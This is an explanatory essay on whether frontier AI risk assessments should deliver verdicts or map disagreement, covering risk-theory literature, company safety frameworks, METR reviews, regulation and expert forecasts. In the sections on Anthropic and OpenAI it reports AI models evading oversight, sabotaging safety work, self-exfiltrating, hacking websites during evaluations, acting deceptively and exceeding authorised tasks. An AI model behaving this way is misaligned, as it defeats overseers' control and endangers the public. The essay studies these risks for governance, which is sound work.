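# Should frontier AI risk assessment deliver verdicts or map disagreement and uncertainty?

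## What is the difference between a verdict and a map of disagreement?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, and a small number of companies develop them. Risk assessors judge how much serious harm these models could do. A catastrophic risk is the possibility of harm on a very large scale, such as many deaths or damage from which a society could not easily recover. For example, someone might use a model to build a biological weapon, or its developers might lose control of it. Assessors can deliver a verdict, which is a single conclusion, or a map of disagreement, which shows what conclusions follow from different assumptions, values and readings of the evidence.

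A hypothetical company has trained a new model and must decide whether to release it. Its main worry is biological weapons, so it has run two tests. In the first, volunteers with some training in biology planned a laboratory procedure, half with the model's help and half with only a search engine. The group with the model did moderately better. In the second, testers tried to get past the filter that blocks dangerous questions, and it stopped 97% of attempts. Eight assessors have read the results.

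As a verdict, their report might run like this: the model gives non-experts a modest advantage, the safeguards are strong, the risk is low, and the company should release the model. As a map, it might run like this:

- Five assessors think the volunteers are a fair stand-in for the people one would worry about, and expect the filter to work about as well in use as it did in the test. On those two assumptions the risk is low and release is reasonable.
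- Two assessors expect determined users to find the attempts that work and pass them around, so that a failure rate of 3 in 100 soon stops meaning much. On that assumption the company should release the model only to customers whose identity it has checked.
- One assessor accepts all of the majority's facts and objects to the yardstick. The others compared the model with rival models already on the market. She compares it with a world in which nobody can buy such a model, and by that standard the advantage is too large.

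Both reports use the same evidence, and a reader of the map can still see that most of the assessors favour release. But a reader of the verdict cannot tell that the answer depends on how attackers share what they learn and on what the model is compared with. Adding caveats, or even an error margin, does not turn a verdict into a map. That starts to happen only when someone works out which caveats would change the answer, and what the new answer would be.

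### Appraisal and commitment

Most of the vocabulary for this choice comes from Andy Stirling, a science policy professor at the University of Sussex. In *"Opening up" and "closing down"*, Stirling (2008) distinguished appraisal, which is gathering and judging knowledge about the options before a decision, from commitment, which is the decision itself, such as releasing a model, licensing a crop or building a reactor. An appraisal "closes down" when it narrows policy debate to one answer, and "opens up" when it shows that several answers are defensible.

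*Empowering Designs*, a working paper by Stirling, Leach and colleagues (2007), gives a fuller account of the advice each kind of appraisal produces. Appraisal that closes down produces "unitary and prescriptive" advice, which recommends the one course of action, or the very few, that look best under whatever starting assumptions the appraisers favoured. Appraisal that opens up produces "plural and conditional" advice. In *Keep it complex*, a 2010 essay in *Nature*, Stirling explained that such advice is plural because it covers several reasonable interpretations even-handedly, and conditional because it spells out the questions, assumptions, values or intentions behind each one.

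None of this requires delaying a decision. The imagined company will release its model, withhold it, or release it only to some customers, and any of these choices will rule out the others for a while. The dispute is over whether the assessors should narrow the options during the appraisal or leave that to whoever makes the decision and has to answer for it. Stirling and colleagues also accept that a shortage of time or money can justify a narrow, closed appraisal, as long as nobody then presents the result as objective. Appraisal and decision are harder to keep separate in AI than in the cases they had in mind, at least when, as in the imagined case, one company employs the assessors, makes the decision and sells the product.

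Besides convenience, people may want an appraisal closed down for what Stirling calls instrumental reasons. Those who commission it may want it to justify a decision they already favour, or to give authority to whatever decision comes out. He contrasts this motive with a substantive one (getting a better outcome) and a normative one (running a fair and open process). His main claim in the 2008 paper is that expert analysis and public participation are equally open to instrumental use.

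### What the distinction is not

That claim matters because readers easily confuse opening up with two other things: taking in more information, and letting the public take part.

Ely, van Zwanenberg and Stirling (2013), in *Broadening out and opening up technology assessment*, distinguish between the inputs and outputs of an appraisal. Appraisers "broaden out" the inputs when they consider more options, effects and kinds of knowledge, and they "open up" the outputs when they report how the answer varies. An appraisal can do both, either or neither. If a company consulted three hundred specialists and published one sentence, its appraisal would be broad but closed. An analyst with a single test result could produce a narrow but open appraisal by publishing what the result implies under five different assumptions.

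Citizens' juries are among the most participatory forms of appraisal, and they usually produce a verdict. Stirling and colleagues describe one that met in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh in 2001 to consider "2020 Vision", the state government's plan for competitive commercial farming, in which genetically modified (GM) crops played a key part. Critics of the plan assembled 19 jurors, mostly women and mostly from dalit or adivasi communities (low-caste and indigenous groups), because such people had had no say in it. Over several days the jurors questioned 13 witnesses, including state officials and the seed company Monsanto. They then rejected the plan, along with GM crops, contract farming and machinery that replaces labour. British and Indian officials called the process rigged, as did the directors of the British institutes that had helped to convene it.

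The working paper, some of whose authors were close to the events, credits the jury with opening up a debate that officials had kept closed, and defends the deliberately unrepresentative choice of jurors. But it also concludes that the organisers edited out dissent by aiming for one verdict, and would have done better to lay out the separate strands of argument. Observers at the time disagreed about whether the exercise had been broad and open or narrow and closed, which suggests that these labels are harder to apply than their definitions imply. *Opening Up the Politics of Knowledge and Power in Bioscience* (Stirling, 2012) argues more generally that public engagement that presses for consensus can thwart participation as much as any narrow risk assessment.

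Technical analysis can open up a question without public participation. The simplest tool is sensitivity analysis, which means repeating a calculation with different assumptions to see whether the answer changes. An analyst at the imagined company could replace the filter's 3 per cent failure rate with 30 per cent and report which release options remain acceptable. Multicriteria mapping is a more elaborate tool for the same purpose. It is a scoring method that keeps each participant's options, criteria and weights separate.

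### Four states of knowledge

Whether a map is worth making depends on what the assessors know. Here Stirling builds on the economist Frank Knight, who in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921) reserved "risk" for cases where we know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar instances, either by calculation (as with dice) or from past records (as with fire insurance). He used "uncertainty" for cases where we don't know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual to belong to a group of similar instances.

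Stirling added a second dimension. Calculating a risk requires knowing both what might happen and how likely it is. Either or both can be missing, which gives four states. The table has one example of each from the history of technology and one from AI.

| | Outcomes clear and agreed | Outcomes disputed, vague or unimagined |
|---|---|---|
| Firm basis for probabilities | Risk. History: ordinary road accidents. AI: how often a filter misses attack phrases drawn from a fixed, known collection. | Ambiguity. History: GM crops, where people differed over what counted as harm. AI: governments steadily handing decisions to AI systems, which some would call a catastrophe and others progress. |
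| No firm basis for probabilities | Uncertainty. History: severe accidents in nuclear reactors. AI: a biological attack by someone who had a model's help. | Ignorance. History: ozone depletion by CFCs. AI: a dangerous ability for which nobody has thought to write a test. |

In the risk cell the procedure is simple. List the outcomes, multiply the size of each by its probability, and add up. Hansson (2005), in *The Epistemology of Technological Risk*, a philosopher's account independent of the Sussex work, gives an example. An operation carries a 1 per cent chance of an accident that kills five people and a 2 per cent chance of another that kills one, so the expected number of deaths is 0.01 × 5 + 0.02 × 1 = 0.07. If those percentages rest on long records, any competent analyst will get 0.07, and there is no factual disagreement to map. (Whether 0.07 is acceptable is another matter. As Hansson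 points out, the sum leaves out who bears the danger and who gets the benefit.)

In the uncertainty cell, the outcome is clear enough, but combining the probabilities is difficult. Suppose an accident happens only if two safety valves fail in the same year, and records show that each valve has a 1 in 500 chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in 250,000. But Hansson notes that faulty maintenance or extreme heat may affect both valves. In the worst case, where the valves always fail together, the chance is 1 in 500, which is 500 times higher. The analyst cannot tell from the records on single valves which figure is nearer the truth.

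Nuclear power suggests that confident risk models can be badly wrong in practice. According to Stirling, in *Politics in the language of uncertainty*, regulators' models long put the chance of a large radioactive release below one in 1,000,000 per reactor per year, but the actual record is worse than one in 4,000. He counts the three meltdowns at Fukushima in 2011 as three events, alongside Chernobyl in 1986, although a single tsunami caused all three. Counting Fukushima once would halve the rate, and the models would still be wrong by a factor of more than a hundred. The rate comes from a handful of events across many reactor designs, so it supports the general point about models but is a poor guide to any particular reactor.

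Ambiguity is a different problem because better data may not resolve it. According to Stirling, much of the GM crop dispute was about whether "harm" meant harm to health, ecosystems, small farmers' livelihoods, or a fair distribution of control over patents. Estimating the probability of harm requires specifying what counts as harm, and people disagreed about that. The eighth assessor in the imagined case has the same problem with her colleagues. "Is this safe?" and "Is this worse than what is already on sale?" are separate questions, and the same test results can support answering no to both.

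Stirling supports this with a theorem by Kenneth Arrow, who proved that, with three or more options, no method of merging individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of modest-looking conditions all at once. For example, suppose three advisers rank full release, restricted release and no release. The first prefers them in that order. The second prefers restricted release, then no release, then full release. The third thinks restrictions only create false comfort, and prefers no release, then full release, then restricted release. Two of the three advisers then prefer full release to restricted release, two prefer restricted release to no release, and two prefer no release to full release. Majority voting therefore gives no consistent ranking, even though the advisers don't dispute any facts.

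From this, Stirling concludes that where ambiguity prevails, definitive science-based decisions are "a fundamental contradiction in terms". That seems too strong. Arrow's result means that a unique answer isn't guaranteed, but many real groups have preferences that align well enough to produce one. A regulator with the legal authority to choose a yardstick can also choose one openly and get a definite answer by that yardstick.

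In the last cell, the assessment leaves out a possible outcome entirely. CFCs were once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and assessors approved them in the 1960s. Wynne (2019), in *False Dogmas of Science in Understanding the PP*, notes that those assessors did not know that the gases drift up into the stratosphere, or how they react there under ultraviolet light. Ozone loss was missing from their list of possible harms, rather than listed with too low a probability. Scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985.

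One can take this too far, since almost any decision might have terrible consequences that nobody has thought of. Hansson recalls a 1969 letter in *Nature* warning that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, might spread and replace all the natural water on Earth. Polywater turned out not to exist, but researchers who heeded the warning would not have run the experiments that showed this. He suggests four informal tests for when to take unknown dangers seriously: whether acting leaves much more unknown than not acting, whether the thing is truly new, whether its effects could spread without limit in space or time, and whether it disturbs a complex system that may not recover its balance. A new frontier model plausibly passes the second test. It plausibly passes the third as well if the developer publishes its weights (the numbers that make it work), because others can then copy them and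 the developer cannot take them back. A routine update to an old model would probably pass none of the four.

### The Bayesian reply

Many economists and philosophers think the distinction between risk and uncertainty is a mistake. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, and a person always has one or can be brought to state one. The odds at which she would take either side of a bet on an event give her probability for it, however unusual the event. SUERF's *Radical uncertainty*, which is critical of this tradition, quotes Milton Friedman as rejecting Knight's distinction outright on these grounds.

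Roser (2017), in *The Irrelevance of the Risk-Uncertainty Distinction*, poses a dilemma for the view. If "having a probability" means having any probability at all, policy-makers almost always have one. If it means having one backed by good evidence, they often do not, but they should still use the best they have, since discarding weak information is no better than using it. Either way, the distinction makes no practical difference. Roser concludes only that the case for caution cannot rest on probabilities being absent, not that caution is misplaced.

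Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty helps the other side less than his reputation suggests. LeRoy and Singell (1987), in *Knight on Risk and Uncertainty*, argue that he accepted subjective probabilities and used "uncertainty" to mean situations in which insurance markets break down. Knight also concedes that when only a single instance is at stake, whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to conduct. He adds that sensible people hardly ever treat a case as wholly isolated, except perhaps when their whole fortune or their life depends on it. A catastrophic risk looks a lot like that exception, so on Knight's account the distinction may matter least to a single decision-maker in the cases where people now invoke it.

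Stirling answers that people can state probabilities under uncertainty, but different people will reasonably state different ones, and no calculation turns these into a single objective value. Suppose one assessor puts the chance that a release leads to a mass-casualty attack at 1 in 10,000 and another puts it at 1 in 50. Both may have applied Bayesian reasoning without error. If the company will tolerate a chance of 1 in 1,000, it should go ahead by the first estimate and stop by the second. It could pool the two estimates, but it would then need a reason to trust the pooling rule.

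The two positions are closer than their language suggests. The Bayesian argument is hard to fault as an account of what one person should do with her own beliefs, but the case for mapping concerns what a group of assessors should report to someone else. A Bayesian can also distinguish a well-founded 1 in 1,000 from a guessed one, since she will revise the guess much more when new evidence arrives. That makes the left-hand cells of the table look more like two ends of a scale than two kinds of knowledge. *Precaution in the Governance of Technology* (Stirling, 2016) is largely consistent with this, since it calls the scheme a heuristic and not a taxonomy, and says that the four states usually occur together. The Bayesian reply is weaker against the right-hand column. A person can set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of", but she can't work out from that number what to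 guard against, or use any probability to settle which outcomes ought to count as harm.

### The case for each

One argument for verdicts is that decision-makers usually know less about the evidence than the assessors do. If the assessors hand over their disagreement unresolved, the people least equipped to weigh the evidence have to do it. Even Stirling and colleagues grant that a single recommendation makes the practical implications plain and gives the decision a clear justification. A verdict also exposes assessors to being wrong in a way that a conditional statement rarely does.

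Claims of uncertainty can also be abused. *Mischaracterizing Uncertainty in Environmental-Health Sciences* lists seven ways in which scientists can pass off lethal, measurable risks as mere uncertainty, with diesel exhaust particles as the example. Pancost and Lewandowsky, writing about climate change, describe people who use "the science is not settled" as a reason to do nothing, when in their view greater uncertainty means greater risk. An AI developer keen to release a model could likewise call a danger uncertain when its own tests had measured it quite well.

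One argument for mapping disagreement is that it exposes the assumptions behind each answer. If equally competent assessors reach different answers because they start from different assumptions, choosing among those assumptions is part of the decision, and a verdict hides that choice. A verdict may also leave out a minority view that later proves correct. Stirling notes that people outside formal risk assessment raised the early warnings about ozone depletion and mad cow disease. He adds, based only on his own experience on advisory committees, that single definitive statements are the easiest kind of advice to manipulate politically, though he doesn't claim that plural advice is immune. His example of plural advice is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which publishes its members' conflicting recommendations and their reasons but still sets an interest rate.

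## How do frontier AI risk assessments reach their conclusions today?

Most frontier AI risk assessments end in a verdict. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the leading developers, each have a safety framework, a policy that says which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The companies use different terms but follow much the same steps. Each company tests what a model can do, compares the results with thresholds, checks whether its safeguards are strong enough, forms an overall judgement and decides whether to release the model. Every step takes some judgement, and outsiders can see some of these judgements much better than others.

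### From test scores to a release decision

Anthropic uses a test called CoBench to help decide whether its models could replace its own researchers. The test consists of problems that came up in Anthropic's work and that its staff have since solved, and the score is the share of them whose root cause a model can diagnose. Model 2, an unreleased model that Anthropic uses internally, scored 62.8%. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully stand in for its research staff would score about 85%. Mowshowitz, a writer who covers AI, notes in his critical commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company first removed the problems an earlier model already solved reliably, so 62.8% is a score on the harder problems and not a share of all research work. A careful reader can see that choice, but the 85% threshold is harder to check because the problems are internal and outsiders have to take their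 difficulty largely on trust.

The model abilities most useful for AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), by staff at METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

Companies usually write their risk thresholds in ordinary English. In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it could open up unprecedented ones. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework has "critical capability levels", with lower alert thresholds to give early warning. Someone has to decide whether a model's test scores show that it meets one of these descriptions, and sometimes the company does this openly. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July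 2025, it treated the system as High in biology as a precaution, and stated that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm.

A model crosses Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research if automation has doubled the pace of AI progress compared with the pace before AI began to speed up the work. This has to be estimated, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have progressed without its own models. Anthropic concluded that its models of July 2026 had not crossed the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold.

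Readers cannot settle this for themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Much of that evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Anthropic redacted the material because it could help other developers go faster, which is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR did publish a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

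The company that applies a threshold can also rewrite it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists new wordings for two thresholds, one on automated research and one on novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz finds the first acceptable but worries that the second now covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human experts, and omits other ways it might help. He expects any frontier developer to adjust a threshold that a model crosses harmlessly, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold covers it. That may be sensible, but it means readers can't reliably predict the result from the written rule.

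Assessments next consider safeguards, such as the filters Anthropic runs to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a gap in these filters that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved about 50,000 people. Chats from contractors who give feedback on the models were labelled as internal use, so the filters never ran on them. The imagined company's 97% success rate would not account for chats that never reach the filter. Anthropic disclosed the gap itself and, according to Mowshowitz, worries mainly about similar mistakes it has not found. Filter tests can't determine how much to allow for those mistakes, so assessors have to use their judgement.

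After the safeguards comes the overall judgement, and a one-word verdict can leave out much of the uncertainty behind it. Anthropic summarises its biological risk as low but not negligible, yet its figures for a new kind of biological weapon, far worse than COVID-19, cover a wide range. As Mowshowitz gives them, each threat actor has a 1–10% chance of trying to make one, each attempt has a 1–10% chance of succeeding, and a successful weapon has a 5–20% chance per decade of being released, on purpose or by accident. Multiplied together, these give between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 per actor. The totals he reports run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range that matches what ten such actors would produce. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too low even at their high ends, and that 1 in 50 per decade would be a very serious risk.

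The last step is the decision, which the verdict informs but does not determine. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. At Google DeepMind, a model that has reached a critical capability level needs a safety case (a structured argument that it is safe enough for a stated use), and a governance body judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's ratings cover Model 2, but the company has no plans to release it. Mowshowitz guesses that the model may be specialised for internal work or too dangerous to release, or that releasing it might speed up competitors.

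The link between a finding and a decision has also become looser. In February Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its voluntary policy. Nathan Calvin, an advocate for AI safety legislation, criticises that version for dropping the company's unilateral commitment to slow down or stop if it cannot show that the risk is under control. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. The August report also has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's work at the frontier, and concludes that continuing this work passes a cost-benefit test. Anthropic makes these value judgements openly, but it is also the company that would have to stop.

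### Anthropic's argument for "low"

The August report's section on misalignment shows how Anthropic reaches such a judgement. A model is misaligned, roughly, when it does something that a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find unethical, illegal or clearly objectionable, or that conflicts with the model's written constitution. Anthropic counts hidden reasoning as well as visible actions. It then considers only misalignment that could lead to catastrophe, and lists eight pathways to it. For instance, a model might quietly do poor work on safety research, plant weaknesses in code for later models to exploit, copy itself to outside computers, or undermine decisions within a major government.

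Anthropic defines the risk as the total catastrophic harm expected despite safeguards. For each kind of misalignment, this is the probability that it exists, times the harm expected if it does, times the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. The table sets out the argument about unintended misalignment.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm to expect before safeguards | Chance that safeguards work |
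|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Anthropic has observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Likely (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and present in many situations | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No separate claim | Somewhat likely (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and present only in particular situations | Combined with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Likely (Claim 5) |

The claims are in words, so nobody can multiply them. The formula still helps critics pinpoint the step they dispute. Mowshowitz, for example, rejects Claim 6. He argues that if severe misalignment is widespread and Anthropic has not found it, the company has misunderstood its own models so badly that its safeguards probably won't work either.

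Three more claims support the argument. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways are enough to base the assessment on, and Claim 8 is that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low. Claim 1, the most important, is that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do much reasoning or acting that Anthropic's oversight would miss. Much of the rest depends on Claim 1, because not having seen severe misbehaviour is good evidence that there is none only if the models can't hide it.

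Mowshowitz thinks Claim 1 is probably true for now, but doubts that Anthropic would notice trouble as reliably as its argument requires. During one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic found this only in a later review, which it began after similar events at OpenAI. Mowshowitz also points out that a list of eight pathways gives little protection against a ninth. This is ignorance in Stirling's sense, and ruling out the eight with more confidence does not address it.

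Anthropic judged that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of very low, but it chose "low" because recent cybersecurity incidents had made it less certain. The adjustment was cautious and visible, but somewhat informal, since cyberattacks are not among the report's main threat models. Mowshowitz points out that the total risk can't be very low if one of its parts, the risk from deliberate misalignment in Claim 8, is only low. He knows of no strict definition that separates "very low", "low" and "medium", and after reading largely the same text, he would lean towards medium.

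Even the change since February is hard to interpret. In its February report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the overall risk as "very low but not negligible" and counted innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations as part of the threat. According to Mowshowitz, the August analysis leaves such mistakes out. The rating went up while the definition of the threat became narrower, at least in that respect, so comparing the two ratings does not show how much the risk has changed.

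The August report contains some of the information needed to map disagreement and uncertainty. Anthropic lists ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and publishes its own model Claude's review of the assessment. It also acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false, but it doesn't give the rating that would follow in that case, as a full conditional conclusion would.

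### METR's agreement

In October 2026, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review relatively lightweight, and they based it solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks.

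METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. A reader given only the verdicts would see that the two organisations agreed, but would miss METR's reasons and reservations. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited, and gave much less weight to safeguards or alignment training (training meant to give a model the intended goals and behaviour). It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also read examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, which led it to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

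An invented example shows why the reasons behind a risk estimate matter. Suppose two assessors each estimate the chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and the chance that a seriously misaligned model could cause a catastrophe despite the safeguards. The first trusts the training and puts these at 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2. The second doubts the training but thinks the model is not very capable, and puts them at 1 in 10 and 1 in 200. Both therefore estimate the overall risk at 1 in 2,000 and report it as "low". If the company then builds a model so capable that it would certainly cause a catastrophe if misaligned, the first assessor's estimate rises to 1 in 1,000 and the second's to 1 in 10.

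METR's reason for agreeing therefore gets weaker as these companies build more capable models. Good alignment training could keep the risk low for longer if it works as well on later models as on current ones. Safeguards could too, though a filter or monitor that catches today's models may not catch more capable ones. Anthropic's reasons overlap with METR's, however, because much of Anthropic's case depends on Claim 1, which is also about what the models cannot yet do. If models get better at hiding what they do, Anthropic loses some of its evidence that the training worked.

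In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had already agreed with a verdict of very low risk partly because the models of that time had limited abilities. METR (2026) later found the argument in the February report's section on automated research inadequate but accepted the conclusion on other evidence. A company can therefore keep getting reviewers to agree with its conclusions without persuading them of its argument. METR's view would be more useful to whoever has to decide about the next model if it were stated conditionally: the risk is low while the models lack certain abilities, and there is not yet a good case for calling it low once they have them.

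Outside review of Anthropic's risk reports is still partly at the company's discretion. Since April 2026, Anthropic has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, to request external reviews of the reports and approve the reviewers. Mowshowitz notes that the trust had not requested a review of the August report.

### A model that OpenAI did not release

Verdicts can also be negative. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on September 28, 2026, that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to the *Journal*, the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

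This is decent evidence that a frontier developer's assessment can change a release plan at real commercial cost. Giving a single verdict also worked well here. OpenAI needed an answer before October, and a document showing that some staff would release the model under certain assumptions might have made it easier to go ahead.

A negative verdict is easier to justify than a positive one, though. If a model deceives people in tests, that alone may be reason enough to hold it back. To approve a model, the company has to argue that its tests missed nothing important, and for that it needs something like all eight of Anthropic's claims. Outsiders also learn little from being told only that a model failed. They would need the pass mark and the scores to tell whether GPT-6.1 Astra failed narrowly or badly, and whether its successor passed because it behaved better or because the standard or the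 test had changed.

### Laws that call for a yes or no

The European Union comes closest to requiring a verdict. Its AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, which are harms that could affect the whole EU market or society. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) prescribes what form the conclusion should take, which the act does not. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the act, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed.

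Under the code's safety and security chapter, a signatory defines tiers of risk in advance, based at least partly on what models can do. It must allow a safety margin for the limits of its tests and safeguards. It may develop, sell or use the model only if it decides that each systemic risk and the overall systemic risk are acceptable. The signatory chooses the criteria and applies them to its own model, although the European Commission has been able to investigate and fine providers since August 2026.

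The same code also requires part of a map. Signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report that justifies their answer and describes the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic, that the risk is acceptable until models can do certain things undetected, would fit well in such a report. However, the public will see at most a summary.

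California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new frontier model. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about that risk, but the law does not forbid them to release a model whose risk they consider high. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with the governor brought the law much closer to California's.

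### How much confidence do the frameworks imply?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects advanced AI to cause human extinction if development continues on its present course, objects to the whole approach because it thinks safety frameworks imply more confidence than anyone can reasonably have. A company that relies on thresholds has to believe that it has thought of the important dangers, that its tests reveal what a model can really do, and that it will notice a danger in time.

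*Declare and Justify*, by MIRI researchers Barnett and Thiergart (2024), lists assumptions behind AI evaluations and argues that developers cannot currently justify many of them. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators should make developers state and defend each assumption, and should halt development if the defence is inadequate. Their proposal combines the two styles of assessment by making the assumptions explicit and then applying a strict rule to reach a verdict.

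Some support comes from people who do not share MIRI's outlook. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report good results on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. She thinks it is hard to say confidently how high the risk could be even a few months ahead.

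The best reply is that a framework needs much less confidence than MIRI supposes. Anthropic's claim was about particular models as of July 15, 2026, not about how to make a superhuman AI safe. There can be good grounds for thinking a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe even if no one understands its goals. Companies will also keep making release decisions whether or not they write down their reasoning, and writing it down lets critics examine it. Mowshowitz was sceptical of risk reports at first but changed his mind because Anthropic disclosed embarrassing failures it could have kept quiet.

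METR's review partly supports both sides. METR, an outside group with access to unpublished material, did conclude that the risk was "low", so that conclusion was not absurd. But its argument depended on the models being weak, and it did not think the company could confidently rule out misalignment with its methods. The reply to MIRI is therefore fairly strong for the models of July 2026, but it will get weaker as models improve unless the evidence about alignment and safeguards also improves.

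### An assessment that stops before the verdict

The International AI Safety Report, by contrast, summarises the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people might manage them, and makes no policy recommendations. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led its second edition, published in February 2026 with contributions from more than 100 experts and the backing of over 30 countries and several international organisations. It reports that some experts consider scenarios in which humans lose control of AI implausible, while others think them likely enough, or severe enough, to need attention now.

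That is more open than anything the developers publish, but the report had an easier task because it did not have to cover whether a particular model should be released next month. It also falls short of plural and conditional advice in Stirling's full sense, which would set out which policy makes sense if the sceptics are right and which makes sense if the worried experts are. A minister can learn from the report that the experts disagree, but must still work out how to respond.

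## How far do experts disagree about catastrophic AI risk, and over what?

Experts who find loss of control implausible and experts who think it needs attention now give very different probabilities of catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two computer scientists at the extremes. Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero. An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

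Two individuals may be outliers, so surveys of groups are more informative. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, has run several. It puts the same questions to subject experts and to superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. In 2022 it held a tournament on existential risks in which, according to Hadshar, 169 forecasters went through four stages of deliberation. In 2023 it brought together two small groups who disagreed sharply about AI. Since 2025 it has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which answers new questions roughly every month. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the panel's answers from May and June 2026.

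In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) instead ran a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and then answer again. The table shows some of their results beside the institute's. The tournament figure comes from *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*.

| Group | Outcome | By | Chance |
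|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2.13% |
| Sceptical group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group, 2023 | AI causes extinction or unrecoverable collapse | 2100 | 20% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity | 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
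| LEAP experts, 2026 | AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 2050 | 62% |
| Delphi experts, 2025 | More than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous AI capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% if nobody adds new safeguards |

Much of this spread comes from differences in the outcomes and dates the experts were asked about, rather than from disagreement among them. In the same three weeks, the same LEAP panel gave a 62% chance to one kind of AI disaster and at most 10% to another. The Delphi experts gave far higher estimates than the panel, whose median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid, but the two groups were judging different outcomes. The panel's catastrophe means some 800 million deaths, while the Delphi study's threshold is one million deaths or a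 $100 billion loss. A loss of that size is not a remote prospect, since the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025 and the median LEAP expert expects $46–70 billion in 2031. The Delphi figure is also a mean, which a few very high answers can pull up, while the LEAP figures are medians.

The two 2023 groups did answer the same question, and their medians differ by a factor of more than 160.

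### Eight weeks of argument

The institute called the 2023 project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that people who disagree work together to find out why. It ran for eight weeks in April and May, and the institute published the results in 2024. The 22 participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The 11 in the concerned group were all domain experts, referred by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and by others in the effective altruism community, where concern about AI is common. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

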